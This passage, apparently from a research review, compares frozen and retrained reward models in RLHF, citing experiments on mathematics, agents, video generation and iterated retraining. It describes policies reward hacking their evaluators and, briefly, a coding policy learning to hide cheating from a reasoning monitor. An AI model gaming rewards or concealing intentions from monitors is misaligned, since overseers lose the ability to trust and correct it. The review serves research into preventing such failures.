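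In the frozen arm, the reward model, VerifyRM, kept the same weights throughout, and its score was the policy's reward. In the updated arm, called Cooper, the reward model trained alongside the policy. For each problem, an answer-checking program picked a correct response from the policy's 16 attempts. A language model rewrote that response to end in a wrong answer, and the program confirmed that it was wrong. The reward model then trained to score the original above the rewritten version. A third arm used only the answer-checking program, with no reward model.

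The arm with the frozen reward model trained well at first. Around step 120, its training reward jumped to nearly 1.0 and its accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark fell from 58% to below 52%, eventually ending at 29.7%. The updated arm's reward stayed near 0.5 throughout. The table gives the final accuracy (%) on all five benchmarks.

| Model and reward | GSM8K | SVAMP | MATH500 | OlympiadBench | Math Odyssey | Mean |
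|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before training | 74.10 | 84.60 | 54.63 | 20.17 | 39.33 | 54.57 |
| Qwen, frozen | 30.78 | 72.04 | 29.70 | 1.43 | 11.89 | 29.17 |
| Qwen, updated | 77.02 | 87.65 | 58.05 | 23.22 | 44.17 | 58.02 |
| Qwen, answer checker alone | 76.44 | 87.26 | 57.55 | 23.33 | 42.83 | 57.48 |
| Llama, before training | 50.39 | 71.33 | 29.58 | 6.41 | 34.77 | 38.50 |
| Llama, frozen | 36.32 | 59.35 | 20.70 | 0.22 | 7.39 | 24.80 |
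| Llama, updated | 57.14 | 73.45 | 34.88 | 8.02 | 39.98 | 42.69 |
| Llama, answer checker alone | 56.56 | 72.24 | 34.20 | 7.95 | 40.02 | 42.19 |

The means here are calculated from the five scores. For the Qwen model trained with a frozen reward model, the August 2025 version of *Cooper* reports a mean of 38.91 instead of 29.17 and describes a 16% drop. If the five scores are right, the model lost about 25 points, nearly half its accuracy. The paper's mean for Qwen before training, 54.93, also differs slightly from the mean of the five scores.

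The collapse is hard to blame on a poor reward model, because VerifyRM had the correct answer in its input and the policy still learned to write responses that it wrongly scored highly. Ordinary testing would also have given little warning. On the same benchmark, the updated reward model's accuracy stayed around 89.7% throughout training, compared with 89.4% for the frozen one. The important difference between them was in how they scored the unusual responses the policy had learned to write, which were evidently rare in the benchmark.

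The evidence for updating the reward model is weaker than the evidence against freezing it. Every update relied on the answer checker, which identified the correct responses and confirmed the wrong ones. The updated arm therefore had both new weights and reliable labels, which the frozen arm lacked. Training with the checker alone as the reward gave scores within about half a point of Cooper's on both models. A developer with such a checker would gain little from keeping the reward model, and one without it could not run these updates. A fairer comparison would retrain VerifyRM on the policy's latest responses with labels of ordinary quality, or give the frozen arm some help from the checker.

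### Frozen arms that kept improving

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, gave both arms that help. Their method, PRIME, trains a policy with 7 billion parameters on mathematics and programming. An answer checker or a set of test cases rewards the whole response, and a process reward model also rewards each token. For the token $y_t$, that reward is

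$$r(y_t) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})},$$

where $\pi_\phi$ is the reward model, itself a language model, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference model. A token earns a positive reward if the reward model considers it more likely than the reference model does. Training $\pi_\phi$ requires only a label for the final result, so the researchers could update it at every step with labels they already had.

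In one comparison, researchers trained a reward model on 500,000 responses written by other language models, then froze it while they trained the policy. At intervals, they tested whether it could tell the current policy's correct responses from its wrong ones. Its accuracy started high and gradually fell. When they instead updated the reward model on the policy's own responses, its accuracy rose, and the policy also did better. These accuracy tests are the most direct evidence for the previous section's account of distribution shift, because they measure the reward model on the responses it has to score. The researchers give both results only as curves, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

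Training with the frozen process reward model did not collapse. The reward still included the checker's result for every response, and a policy can't earn that part by writing wrong answers that the process reward model scores as correct.

The best version of PRIME did not use the 500,000 responses. Its reward model began as a copy of the reference model and learned only from the policy's responses. If that copy had been frozen at the start, every token's reward would have been zero, so a run with the checker alone serves as the comparison with a frozen reward model. After 240 steps, the checker alone had raised the average score on seven benchmarks from 28.8% to 36.9%, and PRIME had raised it to 41.0%. The learned reward thus added about four points, compared with half a point in *Cooper*. Cui and colleagues suggest that the copy did better than the reward model trained on the 500,000 responses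 because it never had to learn from other models' responses.

Policies trained with a frozen reward model did almost as well as those trained with an updated one in several tests in *RLAnything* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026). The policies learned to operate a computer, do household tasks in a text game, and write code. In the first two settings, the reward model is a language model that judges each step as helpful or unhelpful. The policy's reward for a step is the average of three judgements plus a score of 1 or −1 for the final outcome. When the reward model is updated, it gets a higher reward for judgements that agree with the outcome and with its other judgements. For code, the reward model writes tests for the policy's programs to pass. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed or problems solved.

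| Test | Before training | Frozen | Updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer use, familiar tasks | 40.4 | 48.3 | 49.6 |
| Computer use, unfamiliar tasks | 16.1 | 19.8 | 20.0 |
| Text game, familiar tasks | 39.0 | 51.1 | 55.6 |
| Text game, unfamiliar tasks | 44.9 | 59.3 | 61.8 |
| Code, LiveBench | 31.3 | 38.8 | 40.0 |
| Code, LiveCodeBench | 26.9 | 31.4 | 31.7 |
| Code, CodeContests | 21.2 | 25.8 | 26.5 |

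Policies trained with a frozen reward model achieved between 73% and 95% of the improvement of those trained with an updated one. Updating helped most clearly in the text game. On the 230 familiar computer tasks, which were also the training tasks, the gap was three tasks. On the 139 unfamiliar tasks, the two approaches almost tied.

Improving the reward model did not always improve the policy much. On LiveBench, updating the reward model raised the share of its tests that were correct from 27.8% to 73.3%, but the policy's score rose by only 1.2 points. In the text game, the frozen reward model matched a stronger model's judgement of individual steps only 47% of the time, yet the policy still improved by 12 points, probably mostly because of the outcome score.

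The main counterexample to that explanation is *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), which used a frozen reward with no checker in the training loop. The reward came from a critic, a network that predicts whether a response will end in a correct answer. The researchers measured how reliably the critic ranked correct responses above wrong ones, using responses from successive stages of training. They found no significant trend over 310 steps. The steepest decline amounted to losing about 0.02 over the whole run, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

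This result is less reassuring because the measurement covers only runs the researchers considered healthy, and a run in which the critic failed badly might not count as one. Every run that used the critic's continuous score as its reward also got worse later in training, while its responses grew longer or shorter to suit a remaining length bias. A reward model can keep ranking correct answers above wrong ones and still reward something irrelevant among the correct answers and among the wrong ones.

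### Updating can fail too

The fastest collapse occurred in video generation, where the results also give reason for caution about updating the reward model. In *CORE*, Su, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a video generator with 1.3 billion parameters. The generator starts with noise and removes it in stages, and the reward model scores the unfinished video in the compressed form that the generator uses internally. The generator can therefore learn from the reward model's gradients, which show how to change each number in the compressed video to raise the score. Language models in RLHF normally get only the score.

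When the reward model was frozen and nothing else constrained the generator, the score approached its maximum within about 20 updates. The videos began to blur by step 15 and had collapsed by step 100. Continued training on real videos slowed the damage but did not stop it. Over 1,000 steps, the average score rose from 0.64 to 0.74, while a measure of motion in the videos fell from 68 to 28.

The researchers then updated the reward model repeatedly on the generator's latest videos. This helped at first. With the higher of two learning rates, the average of six quality measures rose from 81.4 before training to 82.0 at step 350. By step 450 it had fallen to 71.9 because the generator was producing almost motionless videos. With the lower learning rate, the same collapse happened by step 750. The run with the frozen reward model still averaged 80.6 at step 500.

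These updates didn't use new human judgements of the generator's work. The reward model learned to score real videos above generated ones, regardless of quality, and to score good real videos above poor ones. It could get better at spotting generated videos without getting better at judging quality. Su and colleagues eventually stabilised training by having the generator only match the score of a real video for the same prompt and by keeping its internal features close to that video's.

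The paper reports an average score of 84.1 for its final method, but its appendix lists two runs of that method at the same step with averages of 81.0 and 81.4. Those averages are no better than the untrained generator's and barely above that of the arm with the frozen reward model. The frozen arm's results at step 500 differ between tables, with image quality at 67.1 in one and 60.0 in another. The reward model also shares its lower layers with the generator, so freezing its scoring head may not have kept the scores fixed. The evidence that careless updates can cause a collapse is therefore stronger than the evidence that the final method improves on freezing.

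In tests on clinical counselling and creative writing, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) found that retraining the reward model on exploits discovered during training did not stop language models from hacking it. Retraining raised the reward model's accuracy on a standard test set only from 78.5% to 78.6%.

### Collapse or plateau?

Training with a frozen reward model clearly collapsed in six of about 17 settings across five studies. The settings were nine Atari games, two language models in *Cooper*, one in PRIME, three kinds of task in *RLAnything*, and two versions of the frozen video experiment. The collapses occurred in three of the games, both *Cooper* models, and the video generator without real-video training. The other video run deteriorated more slowly and could count as a seventh. This count excludes the 2017 study, which reports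 its results only as curves. It doesn't give the odds for a new project, since more than half of the settings are Atari games.

Whether a run had an outcome check explains much of the pattern among language models. Both *Cooper* models collapsed with the learned score as their reward, while none of the frozen arms in *PRIME* or *RLAnything* collapsed when they also received an outcome reward. But the studies differ in many other ways, including the policy, the reward model and the task. None of them tested the explanation by repeating a collapsed frozen run with an outcome check added.

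Weak limits on how far the policy could move may be another cause. Hong and colleagues used a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001. If they had subtracted the penalty directly from a score between 0 and 1, a policy that moved 100 nats would have lost only 0.1. They also replaced the reference policy with the current one at every iteration, so the penalty limited how far the policy moved in each iteration but not its total distance from the start. PRIME had no KL penalty, and *RLAnything* used a coefficient of 0.01. The Atari agents had no reference policy. None of these experiments therefore shows how a frozen reward model performs under a strong KL penalty.

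A stronger penalty might only have delayed the collapse, since Gao and colleagues found that it worked much like stopping early. *Cooper* suggests that stopping early could itself have worked well. The Qwen policy trained with a frozen reward model scored about 58% on MATH500 just before it collapsed, and the one trained with an updated reward model finished at 58.05%. A developer who froze the reward model but stopped in time would therefore have reached almost the same score on that benchmark. The sudden jump in training reward would have been a useful warning, although slower reward hacking might not produce one.

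### How far the results carry over

None of the six comparisons used people to label the policy's new responses, whereas Meta collected rounds of human preference judgments for Llama 2. In both Atari comparisons, the labels came from a program that had access to the true score. In *Cooper*, PRIME and *RLAnything*, they came mainly from checks on answers or outcomes, and in *CORE* they came from the assumption that real videos are better than generated ones.

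Human labels would probably make updating less effective. Ibarz and colleagues also trained agents with real annotators, who made mistakes 5% to 10% of the time. Mistakes at that rate did little harm in most games but considerable harm in Montezuma's Revenge. Annotators could also teach the wrong goal. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes let the ball drop to get an easy hit after the restart. Labels also take time to collect. An annotator needs only a few seconds to compare two game clips, but a clinician may need several minutes to compare two pieces of medical advice.

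Checkable tasks also make it easy to see when a policy has gone wrong, as with a fall from 58% to 30% on a mathematics benchmark. If an assistant gradually became more flattering, its developer might see a rising score and satisfied users and not notice the problem for months. Open-ended tasks could therefore suffer more from a frozen reward model than these results suggest, even if the decline is slower.

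The effect of scale is harder to judge. The language models had 1 to 8 billion parameters, apart from a 14-billion-parameter reward model in *RLAnything*, and training lasted a few hundred steps. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models tend to withstand more optimisation, so a commercial developer's frozen model might last longer than VerifyRM did. But commercial runs can be much longer, and a more capable policy may find exploits that a small one would miss.

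None of the six studies ran under a real legal or privacy constraint. The researchers froze the reward model as a baseline for their own method, so they had little reason to make that baseline as strong as possible. A hospital that knew it could not update its reward model for a year would have good reason to collect more varied comparisons beforehand, use a stronger KL penalty and choose a stopping point with fresh tests. The collapse in *Cooper* shows the risk of long training with little restraint, but it is a poor estimate of what a careful developer would lose by freezing the reward model.

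A privacy constraint could also make a frozen reward model fail sooner than the ones in these six experiments, if the noise added for differential privacy makes the model easier to exploit. None of the six used a reward model trained with differential privacy. Testing this would require comparing frozen and updated reward models under the same privacy budget. A rule that forces a developer to discard old comparisons may be less of a problem, since several of the updated reward models reused few old records or none. In their Atari runs, Christiano and colleagues trained the reward model on only the latest 3,000 labels, and each update in *Cooper* and PRIME used only the current batch of responses.

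## How much does retraining in rounds help, and when does it fail?

Retraining the reward model in rounds helps most in the early rounds. In the main controlled study, a policy trained long enough against the first reward model got much worse, while policies trained against retrained models did not. The improvement levelled off after three rounds. Retraining can also fail outright if the new labels are wrong, if every response in the new batch has the same fault, or if the policy has already deteriorated too far.

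### Four rounds with a simulated labeller

*Iterated RLHF* repeats the whole cycle of preference labelling, reward-model training and policy training. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of this cycle on small open models. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models had 70 million, or 160 million in some runs. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced human labellers.

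In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 instructions twice, and the gold model labelled the better answer in each pair. The researchers then trained a new reward model, always from the same starting checkpoint, and optimised a policy against it for 6,000 PPO steps. They ran nearly every setting with eight random seeds. The KL penalty did very little because its weight was 0.0001, so a policy 200 nats from the reference policy lost only 0.02 reward.

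In the first round, the gold score eventually fell steeply and turned negative beyond a KL of about 200 nats. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the reference policy kept a positive gold score even at high KL. The reward model's average score moved closer to the gold score from round to round. But the gains shrank after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth in every version.

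Average scores can hide errors among the highest-scoring responses, which influence policy training the most. Wolf and colleagues therefore also compared the full distributions of reward-model and gold scores. Retraining kept the reward model accurate over a longer stretch of training, but the two distributions still moved apart at high KL in every round, fastest in the first.

The first round was also a weak baseline because its reward model was trained on only 1,000 comparisons. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were little better than chance. Some of the early collapse may therefore have come from too little data rather than from old data.

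### Fresher data or more data?

Retraining usually gives the reward model newer comparisons and more of them. Wolf and colleagues tried three ways of choosing the training data, which helps to separate the effect of newer data from the effect of more data.

| Training data for the reward model | Comparisons | Gold score of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| First round, no refresh | 1,000 | Negative beyond about 200 nats |
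| Fourth round only | 1,000 | Positive even at high KL |
| Equal samples from all four rounds | 1,000 | Slightly better than the fourth round only |
| Everything from all four rounds | 4,000 | Best, especially between 50 and 200 nats |

The reward models in the top two rows had the same amount of data, so fresher comparisons were enough to prevent the collapse. Those in the bottom two rows had the same mix of old and new data, and the extra comparisons improved the policy further. The evidence is a little weaker for the version that used only the latest round, because it was run with four random seeds instead of eight.

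*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) also found that people preferred an assistant trained with newer data. It compared two assistants at Anthropic. The first assistant's reward model was trained only on the original comparisons, and the second's on a mixture that included comparisons of later policies' responses. Crowdworkers preferred the second assistant, but it also had about 20% more data and better training settings. They still preferred it when the researchers repeated the test with equal amounts of data and the same settings.

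A developer who expects a freeze might spend the whole labelling budget before policy training starts, but neither study tested this. In Wolf and colleagues' setting, the developer would train one reward model on 4,000 comparisons of the reference policy's responses. Because of distribution shift, four rounds of 1,000 would probably still do better, but the first reward model had so little data that the difference might be small.

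The version that used only the latest round also shows roughly how a deletion rule would affect results. A developer who has to delete each batch before collecting the next would lose some quality in the middle of the range but would still avoid the collapse. Keeping the weights of the old reward models, if the rule allows it, might recover part of the loss. When the reward models had 70 million parameters, averaging the scores of all four was no better than using the latest, but at 160 million, averaging the scores or taking the lowest worked almost as well as keeping all the data.

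Under a privacy budget, using only the latest batch has the advantage of training on each record once. Keeping all the data means training on the first batch four times, which requires about twice the noise for the same total privacy loss. That noise could cancel some of the benefit of the extra data, but Wolf and colleagues didn't test private reward models.

### Why the policy should start again

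After retraining the reward model, the developer can continue training the latest policy or restart from the reference policy. Wolf and colleagues found that restarting was the most reliable choice. When training continued from the latest policy, policies overoptimised again in the second round, and their average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth, even though their reward models were trained on newer data.

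A policy trained for a long time against a flawed reward model tends to produce a narrow range of responses, and reinforcement learning can only reinforce responses that the policy produces. If good answers now appear once in ten million attempts, a run that samples a million responses will probably include none to reward. The new comparisons may also be less useful, because few include a good response and most only show which of two bad responses is slightly better. The problem gets worse if the same policy continues from round to round, because it starts each round further from the reference policy.

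Wolf and colleagues also tried a compromise that averages the weights of the policies from the start and end of the previous round. Results improved steadily on average, especially with the larger reward model, but the runs that had overoptimised most severely did not recover.

Restarting discards what the earlier policies learned and keeps only the responses they generated for labelling. Those responses can still be valuable, because a policy that has found an exploit supplies examples of it for the next reward model. A developer who must train against a frozen reward model now but expects to update it later should keep the reference policy and some early checkpoints, because a better reward model may not be able to repair the finished policy.

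### What laboratories report

Laboratories were already retraining reward models in rounds before Wolf and colleagues' study. In 2022, Bai and colleagues updated Anthropic's reward models and policies about once a week with new human feedback. Reinforcement learning was making the policies' responses less varied, so the team collected comparisons from several policy snapshots at once, taken from different rounds and points in training.

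*Llama 2* reports more than a million comparisons, collected in 14 weekly batches. As the chat model improved, annotators found its responses harder to tell apart. The share of pairs they marked "negligibly better" or "unsure" rose sharply, while the share marked "significantly better" fell.

A label is less informative when the two responses are close in quality. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people choose the better response 73% of the time if the scores differ by 1, but only 55% of the time if they differ by 0.2, so establishing which response people prefer takes more than 20 times as many labels at the smaller gap. This may be partly why later refreshes help less. With human labellers, the gains may shrink sooner than the simulation suggests, because a gold model can rank close pairs more consistently than people can.

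More recently, Nie and colleagues retrained the reward models for each version of the model behind Meta's social chat products. Seven of the eight publicly released versions did better than the baseline on user engagement in week-long tests. The team also changed the chat model's other training data between versions, so these results don't show how much the new reward models contributed.

Nie and colleagues took two precautions that would also be useful when retraining other reward models. They filtered out pairs whose responses differed too much in length or number of emojis, so that the new reward model would not learn to use either as a proxy for quality. They also trained a second reward model that compares two responses directly, and used it to evaluate policies but not to train them.

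*Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training language models, scores all of the policy's responses with an existing open reward model and does not retrain it. The developers chose their training prompts partly by how well this reward model handled them. The preference dataset HelpSteer3 looked promising because the reward model scored its preferred responses much higher than its rejected ones. During policy training, however, the reward model scored new responses to the dataset's broad and complex instructions inconsistently, so the earlier score gap was a poor guide to its reliability.

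Few laboratories publish this much detail, so it is hard to say how common refreshing is today.

### When the reward model is too simple

Accurate new labels don't guarantee a better policy if the reward model can't represent what people want. In the earlier example, an answer of $\ell$ hundred words had quality $6\ell - \ell^2$, which is highest at 300 words, but the reward model could only represent a straight line. If the current answers average $c$ hundred words, the best line has a slope of $6 - 2c$.

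Suppose the developer refits the line in every round, and the policy then changes its average length by 25 words for each point of slope. The average starts at 150 words and rises to 225, 263, 281 and then 291. Quality rises from 6.75 to 8.44, 8.86, 8.96 and then 8.99, so nearly all the improvement comes in the first two rounds.

If the policy instead trains longer between refreshes and moves 120 words for each point, its average response length goes from 150 words to 510, then to 6, then to 712. Each refresh correctly reverses the direction, but the policy overshoots by more each time. Refreshing more often, or training the policy less between refreshes, would prevent this.

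Wolf and colleagues give a general version of this condition. A reward model is *stable* if a developer can train a policy against it, retrain it on that policy's responses, and get the same reward model back. Repeated retraining leads to a stable reward model under certain mathematical conditions. One is that small changes in the reward model cause only small changes in the policy's responses. PPO doesn't guarantee this, so repeated retraining may never produce a stable reward model.

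In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) study a related failure they call *alignment collapse*. Ordinary policy training treats the current reward model as fixed, although the policy's responses will become training data for the next one. The policy can therefore move towards responses that the reward model overrates, and retraining on those responses can reinforce the error. In their small simulations, collapse was particularly likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true quality of responses, and a larger reward model could help substantially.

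They propose adding a correction to each response's reward. In its simplest form, with individual quality scores instead of comparisons, the correction is proportional to

$$-\,(r - U)\,\lVert \nabla r \rVert^2.$$

$r$ is the reward model's score, $U$ is the true quality, and the last factor measures how strongly training on that response would change the score. If a response has a score of 3 but a true quality of 1, and the last factor is 0.4, the correction is −0.8. An underrated response gets a positive correction.

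The true quality is normally unknown, so Gauthier and colleagues also estimate the correction from how the reward model's predictions changed at its last update. They tested both versions on a language model with 1 billion parameters, and another model judged its answers to 817 questions. The estimated version won 242 comparisons against standard iterated RLHF, lost 201 and tied 374. The version that used the simulated labeller's true preferences won 440 and lost 256, but a real developer would not have that information. They trained only the final layer of the reward model, which may have made it more prone to this problem. They also didn't test a frozen reward model, so the results don't show whether standard retraining was better or worse than none.

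### When every new response has the same fault

A preference label records which response was better but not why. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) built a policy to show how this can undermine retraining the reward model. When a prompt contained the phrase "can you", the policy tended to write either a good answer that used the word "AI" or a poor answer that did not. GPT-4.1 then ranked the answers by helpfulness and harmlessness.

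When GPT-4.1 compared answers with similar content, it chose the one without the word "AI" 79% of the time. But the policy's better answers usually contained the word. Only the preferred answer used it in 41% of the comparisons, and only the rejected answer did in 0.1%. The reward model learned to reward the word, and PPO raised the share of responses containing it from 19% to nearly 100%.

Hahm and colleagues ran this cycle for five rounds. Each new round added comparisons on 2,560 prompts and restarted the policy from the initial model. In the second and third rounds, the word spread about as quickly as before. It spread more slowly in the fourth round and much less in the fifth, but by then response quality was also improving more slowly.

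The refresh took so long to work because the best policy from the previous round used "AI" in almost every response. Both answers in a new pair usually contained the word, so the label gave no evidence about whether people liked it. The new pairs mainly reduced the old pairs' share of the data. If none of the new pairs had been informative, about 14% of comparisons would still have favoured the word in the fifth round.

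The researchers built this fault deliberately and leave open whether it arises in ordinary training, but real policies could have similar patterns, for instance if their more accurate answers also sounded more confident. To separate the two, annotators need to compare answers that are equally accurate but differ in confidence, and the current policy may no longer write such pairs. Including responses from older policies, as Bai and colleagues did, could help. Collecting examples of a known exploit may not be enough, since retraining on them did not stop the hacking in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*.

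### When the new feedback is wrong

If the feedback is corrupted, updating can make an accurate reward model worse. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* studies this problem in four small grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks. In one grid world, the agent earns a point for putting diamonds in a goal area and loses a point for rocks. It can also press a switch that changes the observed reward for rocks to 10 points, although the task is still to collect diamonds. A reward model that kept training on the observed reward would learn to reward rocks.

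In five of the seven tasks, an agent whose reward model was frozen after training on untampered data did as well as an agent trained on the true reward. The researchers did not test a reward model that kept updating.

Freezing the reward model failed badly in a task where the shortest path crosses a forbidden cell. During the reward model's training, a supervisor was always present and penalised the agent for crossing. Later the supervisor was absent half the time, a situation missing from the reward model's training data. In nine of ten runs, the agent with the frozen reward model did worse than the worst run trained on the true reward. In a separate robot task, one agent's predicted reward rose far above what it could actually achieve, while its true performance collapsed.

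The paper's method allows updates but checks suspicious data first. When an observed reward differs from the reward model's prediction, it trains two temporary copies of the agent, one with the new observation and one without. It accepts the observation only if the copy trained with it does at least as well as the other, according to the current estimate of reward. The method matched training on the true reward in all seven tasks, but the robot experiments took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long as ordinary training.

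A developer could check a batch of preference labels in a similar way before a refresh, but nobody has shown that this works for language models. The check also depends on the old reward model being roughly right. If people's preferences had really changed, the check might reject the labels that showed the change.

Corrupted labels could come from annotators who don't check facts, users who reward flattery, or a labelling model that the policy has learned to fool. The updates in *Cooper* largely avoided this risk because a program checked the answers, but most open-ended tasks have no such program.

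### When the policy and the evaluator adapt to each other

In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues warn that updating the policy and the evaluator together can make an exploit permanent. The evaluator learns from the policy's responses while the policy learns to write what the evaluator scores highly. Without outside information about what people want, the policy can end up writing responses that the evaluator scores highly but people would reject.

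The survey's most direct evidence comes from URPO, a method in which one model both answers prompts and judges the answers. The model's own judgements often failed to make it a reliable evaluator, and it also needed human preference data. In another experiment the survey describes, a language model monitored a coding policy's written reasoning for signs of cheating. When the researchers used the monitor's findings in training, the policy could learn to hide its intentions while continuing to cheat.

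Neither example shows a reward model settling into a shared exploit despite regular human labels. In Wolf and colleagues' simulation, the reward model became more accurate over the rounds, but the gold model gave it new outside information in every round. Wang and colleagues also discuss methods that train the evaluator against the policy as an opponent, without new human labels at every step. These methods may expose more of the evaluator's weaknesses, but they still need a reliable way to tell good responses from bad ones.

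Retraining in rounds is riskiest for a developer who can update the reward model but can't collect new human labels. If the developer retrains it every week on a model's judgements instead, the reward model and the policy could stay in close agreement while both get worse. A small set of human comparisons kept out of training could reveal this, as long as it includes responses from the current policy. Without such a set, freezing the reward model and keeping the training run short may be safer.

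## Can the reward model be corrected without new labels?

A developer who cannot collect new human labels can still retrain the reward model if the old comparisons are available and the model's weights can be changed. One method gives more weight to the old comparisons that resemble the current policy's responses. Other methods have a machine label new responses. On a summarisation task, the reweighting method raised the policy's win rate by about ten percentage points. However, the researchers also measured the KL penalty from a newer policy, and that change probably produced most of the gain. Machine-made labels have brought smaller gains, and in a later replication they usually made the policy worse.

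### Reweighting the old comparisons

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (OCRM) starts from a standard statistical identity. To estimate an average over one distribution from samples of another, multiply each sample by the ratio of its two probabilities. The old pairs came from the reference policy, but the reward model now has to score the current policy's responses, so the weight of a pair is

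$$w(x, y_1, y_2) = \frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)\,\pi(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}.$$

The probabilities of the prompt and of the label cancel out, because they don't depend on the policy.

Suppose the log-probability of the first response in a pair has risen from −40 to −38 and that of the second has fallen from −45 to −46. The log-ratio for the pair is 2 − 1 = 1, so its weight is $e$, or about 2.7. If the log-probabilities of both responses in another pair have fallen by 3, that pair's weight is $e^{-6}$, or about 0.0025, so it has almost no influence.

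Training then runs as follows:

1. Train a reward model on the old comparisons in the usual way, and train the policy against it for 100,000 responses.
2. Compute the weight of every old pair from the current policy and the reference policy.
3. Retrain the reward model, multiplying each pair's loss by its weight.
4. Make the current policy the new reference for the KL penalty, reset PPO's value function (a network that predicts how much reward to expect), and train the policy for another 100,000 responses.
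5. Repeat from step 2.

In theory the reward model should change after every policy update, but that would take far too much computation. In the experiments, retraining less often also gave better policies, perhaps because the value function is inaccurate for a while after each reset.

Reweighting can't supply information that the old data lack. In the earlier length example, a straight line fitted to answers of 100 to 200 words had a slope of about 3 points of quality per hundred words. If the policy writes 450-word answers, reweighting can at most emphasize the answers near 200 words, where the slope is 2. The true slope at 450 words is −3, so the corrected reward model would still reward extra length even though it lowers quality.

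### Why the weights need flattening

A response's probability is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens, so small changes multiply. If the two responses in a pair total 100 tokens and the current policy makes each token 20% more likely, the weight is $1.2^{100}$, or about 83 million.

The size of these numbers is partly due to the KL penalty. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the shift under such a penalty as an exponential tilt of the reference policy, which is the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ in the earlier formula for the best policy. Most of the OCRM experiments use $\beta = 0.05$. At that value, if two pairs of responses to the same prompt have total scores that differ by 1, their weights for a fully trained policy differ by a factor of $e^{20}$, or about 485 million.

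A few heavily weighted pairs can therefore determine the whole fit. Statisticians measure the resulting loss of precision by the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted records that would give the same precision. If the logarithms of the weights varied normally with a standard deviation of 3, the 278,496 comparisons in the summarisation experiments would give only as much precision as about 34 equally weighted ones. OCRM's error bound also grows in proportion to the largest weight, and it typically shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons. A largest weight of 10 therefore requires about 100 times as much data as a largest weight of 1 to reach the same bound.

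The researchers therefore raised every weight to the power 0.001. A log-ratio of 100 nats then gives a weight of $e^{0.1}$, or about 1.1, instead of $10^{43}$. In the main language-model experiments, they also replaced the ratio's denominator with a blend of the old and new probabilities, which caps the ratio at 10 and the final weight at 1.002. A pair that has become 100 nats less likely still gets a weight of about 0.9. Keeping the weights this close to 1 solves the variance problem, but it also makes the second reward model's training almost the same as the first's.

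### Gains on summaries and in chat

A gold reward model with 8 billion parameters labelled the comparisons and evaluated the finished policies. The win rate is the percentage of prompts for which the gold model preferred the policy's response to the one in the dataset. For summarisation, the dataset response was a human-written summary of a Reddit post. The table compares training against one frozen reward model with three rounds of OCRM.

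| Task and policy | Frozen | OCRM |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9 | 73.6 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 80.5 | 89.6 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3 | 75.4 |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9 | 79.8 |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3 | 24.5 |
| Chat, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 66.1 | 69.5 |

The first row is the most reliable because it averages three runs (standard deviations were 2.7 points for the frozen arm and 1.7 for OCRM), while the other rows come from single runs. The 28-point gain for the 2.8-billion-parameter model looks inflated, since its frozen arm did worse than the much smaller Pythia model and 17 points worse than DPO on the same comparisons. On chat, the gains were only about three points.

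The summarisation gain doesn't depend on one particular gold model. When GPT-4.1 nano supplied the labels and judged the results, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. In a run that had reached 71.7% after three rounds, a fourth round raised the win rate to 74.4% and a fifth to 74.9%. Three rounds took 653 minutes on eight A100 processors, compared with 549 minutes for ordinary training of the same length.

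### What produced the gain?

OCRM changes both the reward model and the KL reference, so the researchers also tested each change separately, with one run of each version on Pythia 1B.

| Version | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Frozen reward model | 59.6 |
| Frozen, with the value function reset | 60.0 |
| Frozen, with the KL reference moved | 67.5 |
| Full OCRM, three rounds | 71.7 |

Moving the KL reference without changing the reward model accounts for 7.9 of the 12.1 points. The remaining 4.2 points are hard to interpret from single runs, given how much the win rate varied between runs in the main experiment.

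Even if those 4.2 points are real, the weights may not explain them. The researchers tried exponents from 0.001 to 0.03 in two-round runs. A log-ratio of 100 nats gives a weight of 1.1 at the lowest exponent and 20 at the highest, so if the weights helped, raising the exponent should have had a much larger effect. The win rates showed no trend as the exponent rose (74.3%, 70.0%, 74.3% and 72.2%), though all were above the frozen arm's 64.4%. A simpler possibility is that any newly trained reward model helps, because it makes slightly different mistakes and some of the exploits the policy has learned stop working. Retraining with equal weights would test this, but the researchers report no such run.

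Reweighting does work at full strength in a toy problem. The policy chose a point on a plane, and the reward model was a tiny network that could fit the true reward only locally. With reweighting, the policy came close to the best point in three rounds, while ordinary training stalled. This supports the theory of reweighting, but on a plane the old samples can cover the places the policy moves to, and the space of possible summaries is too large for that.

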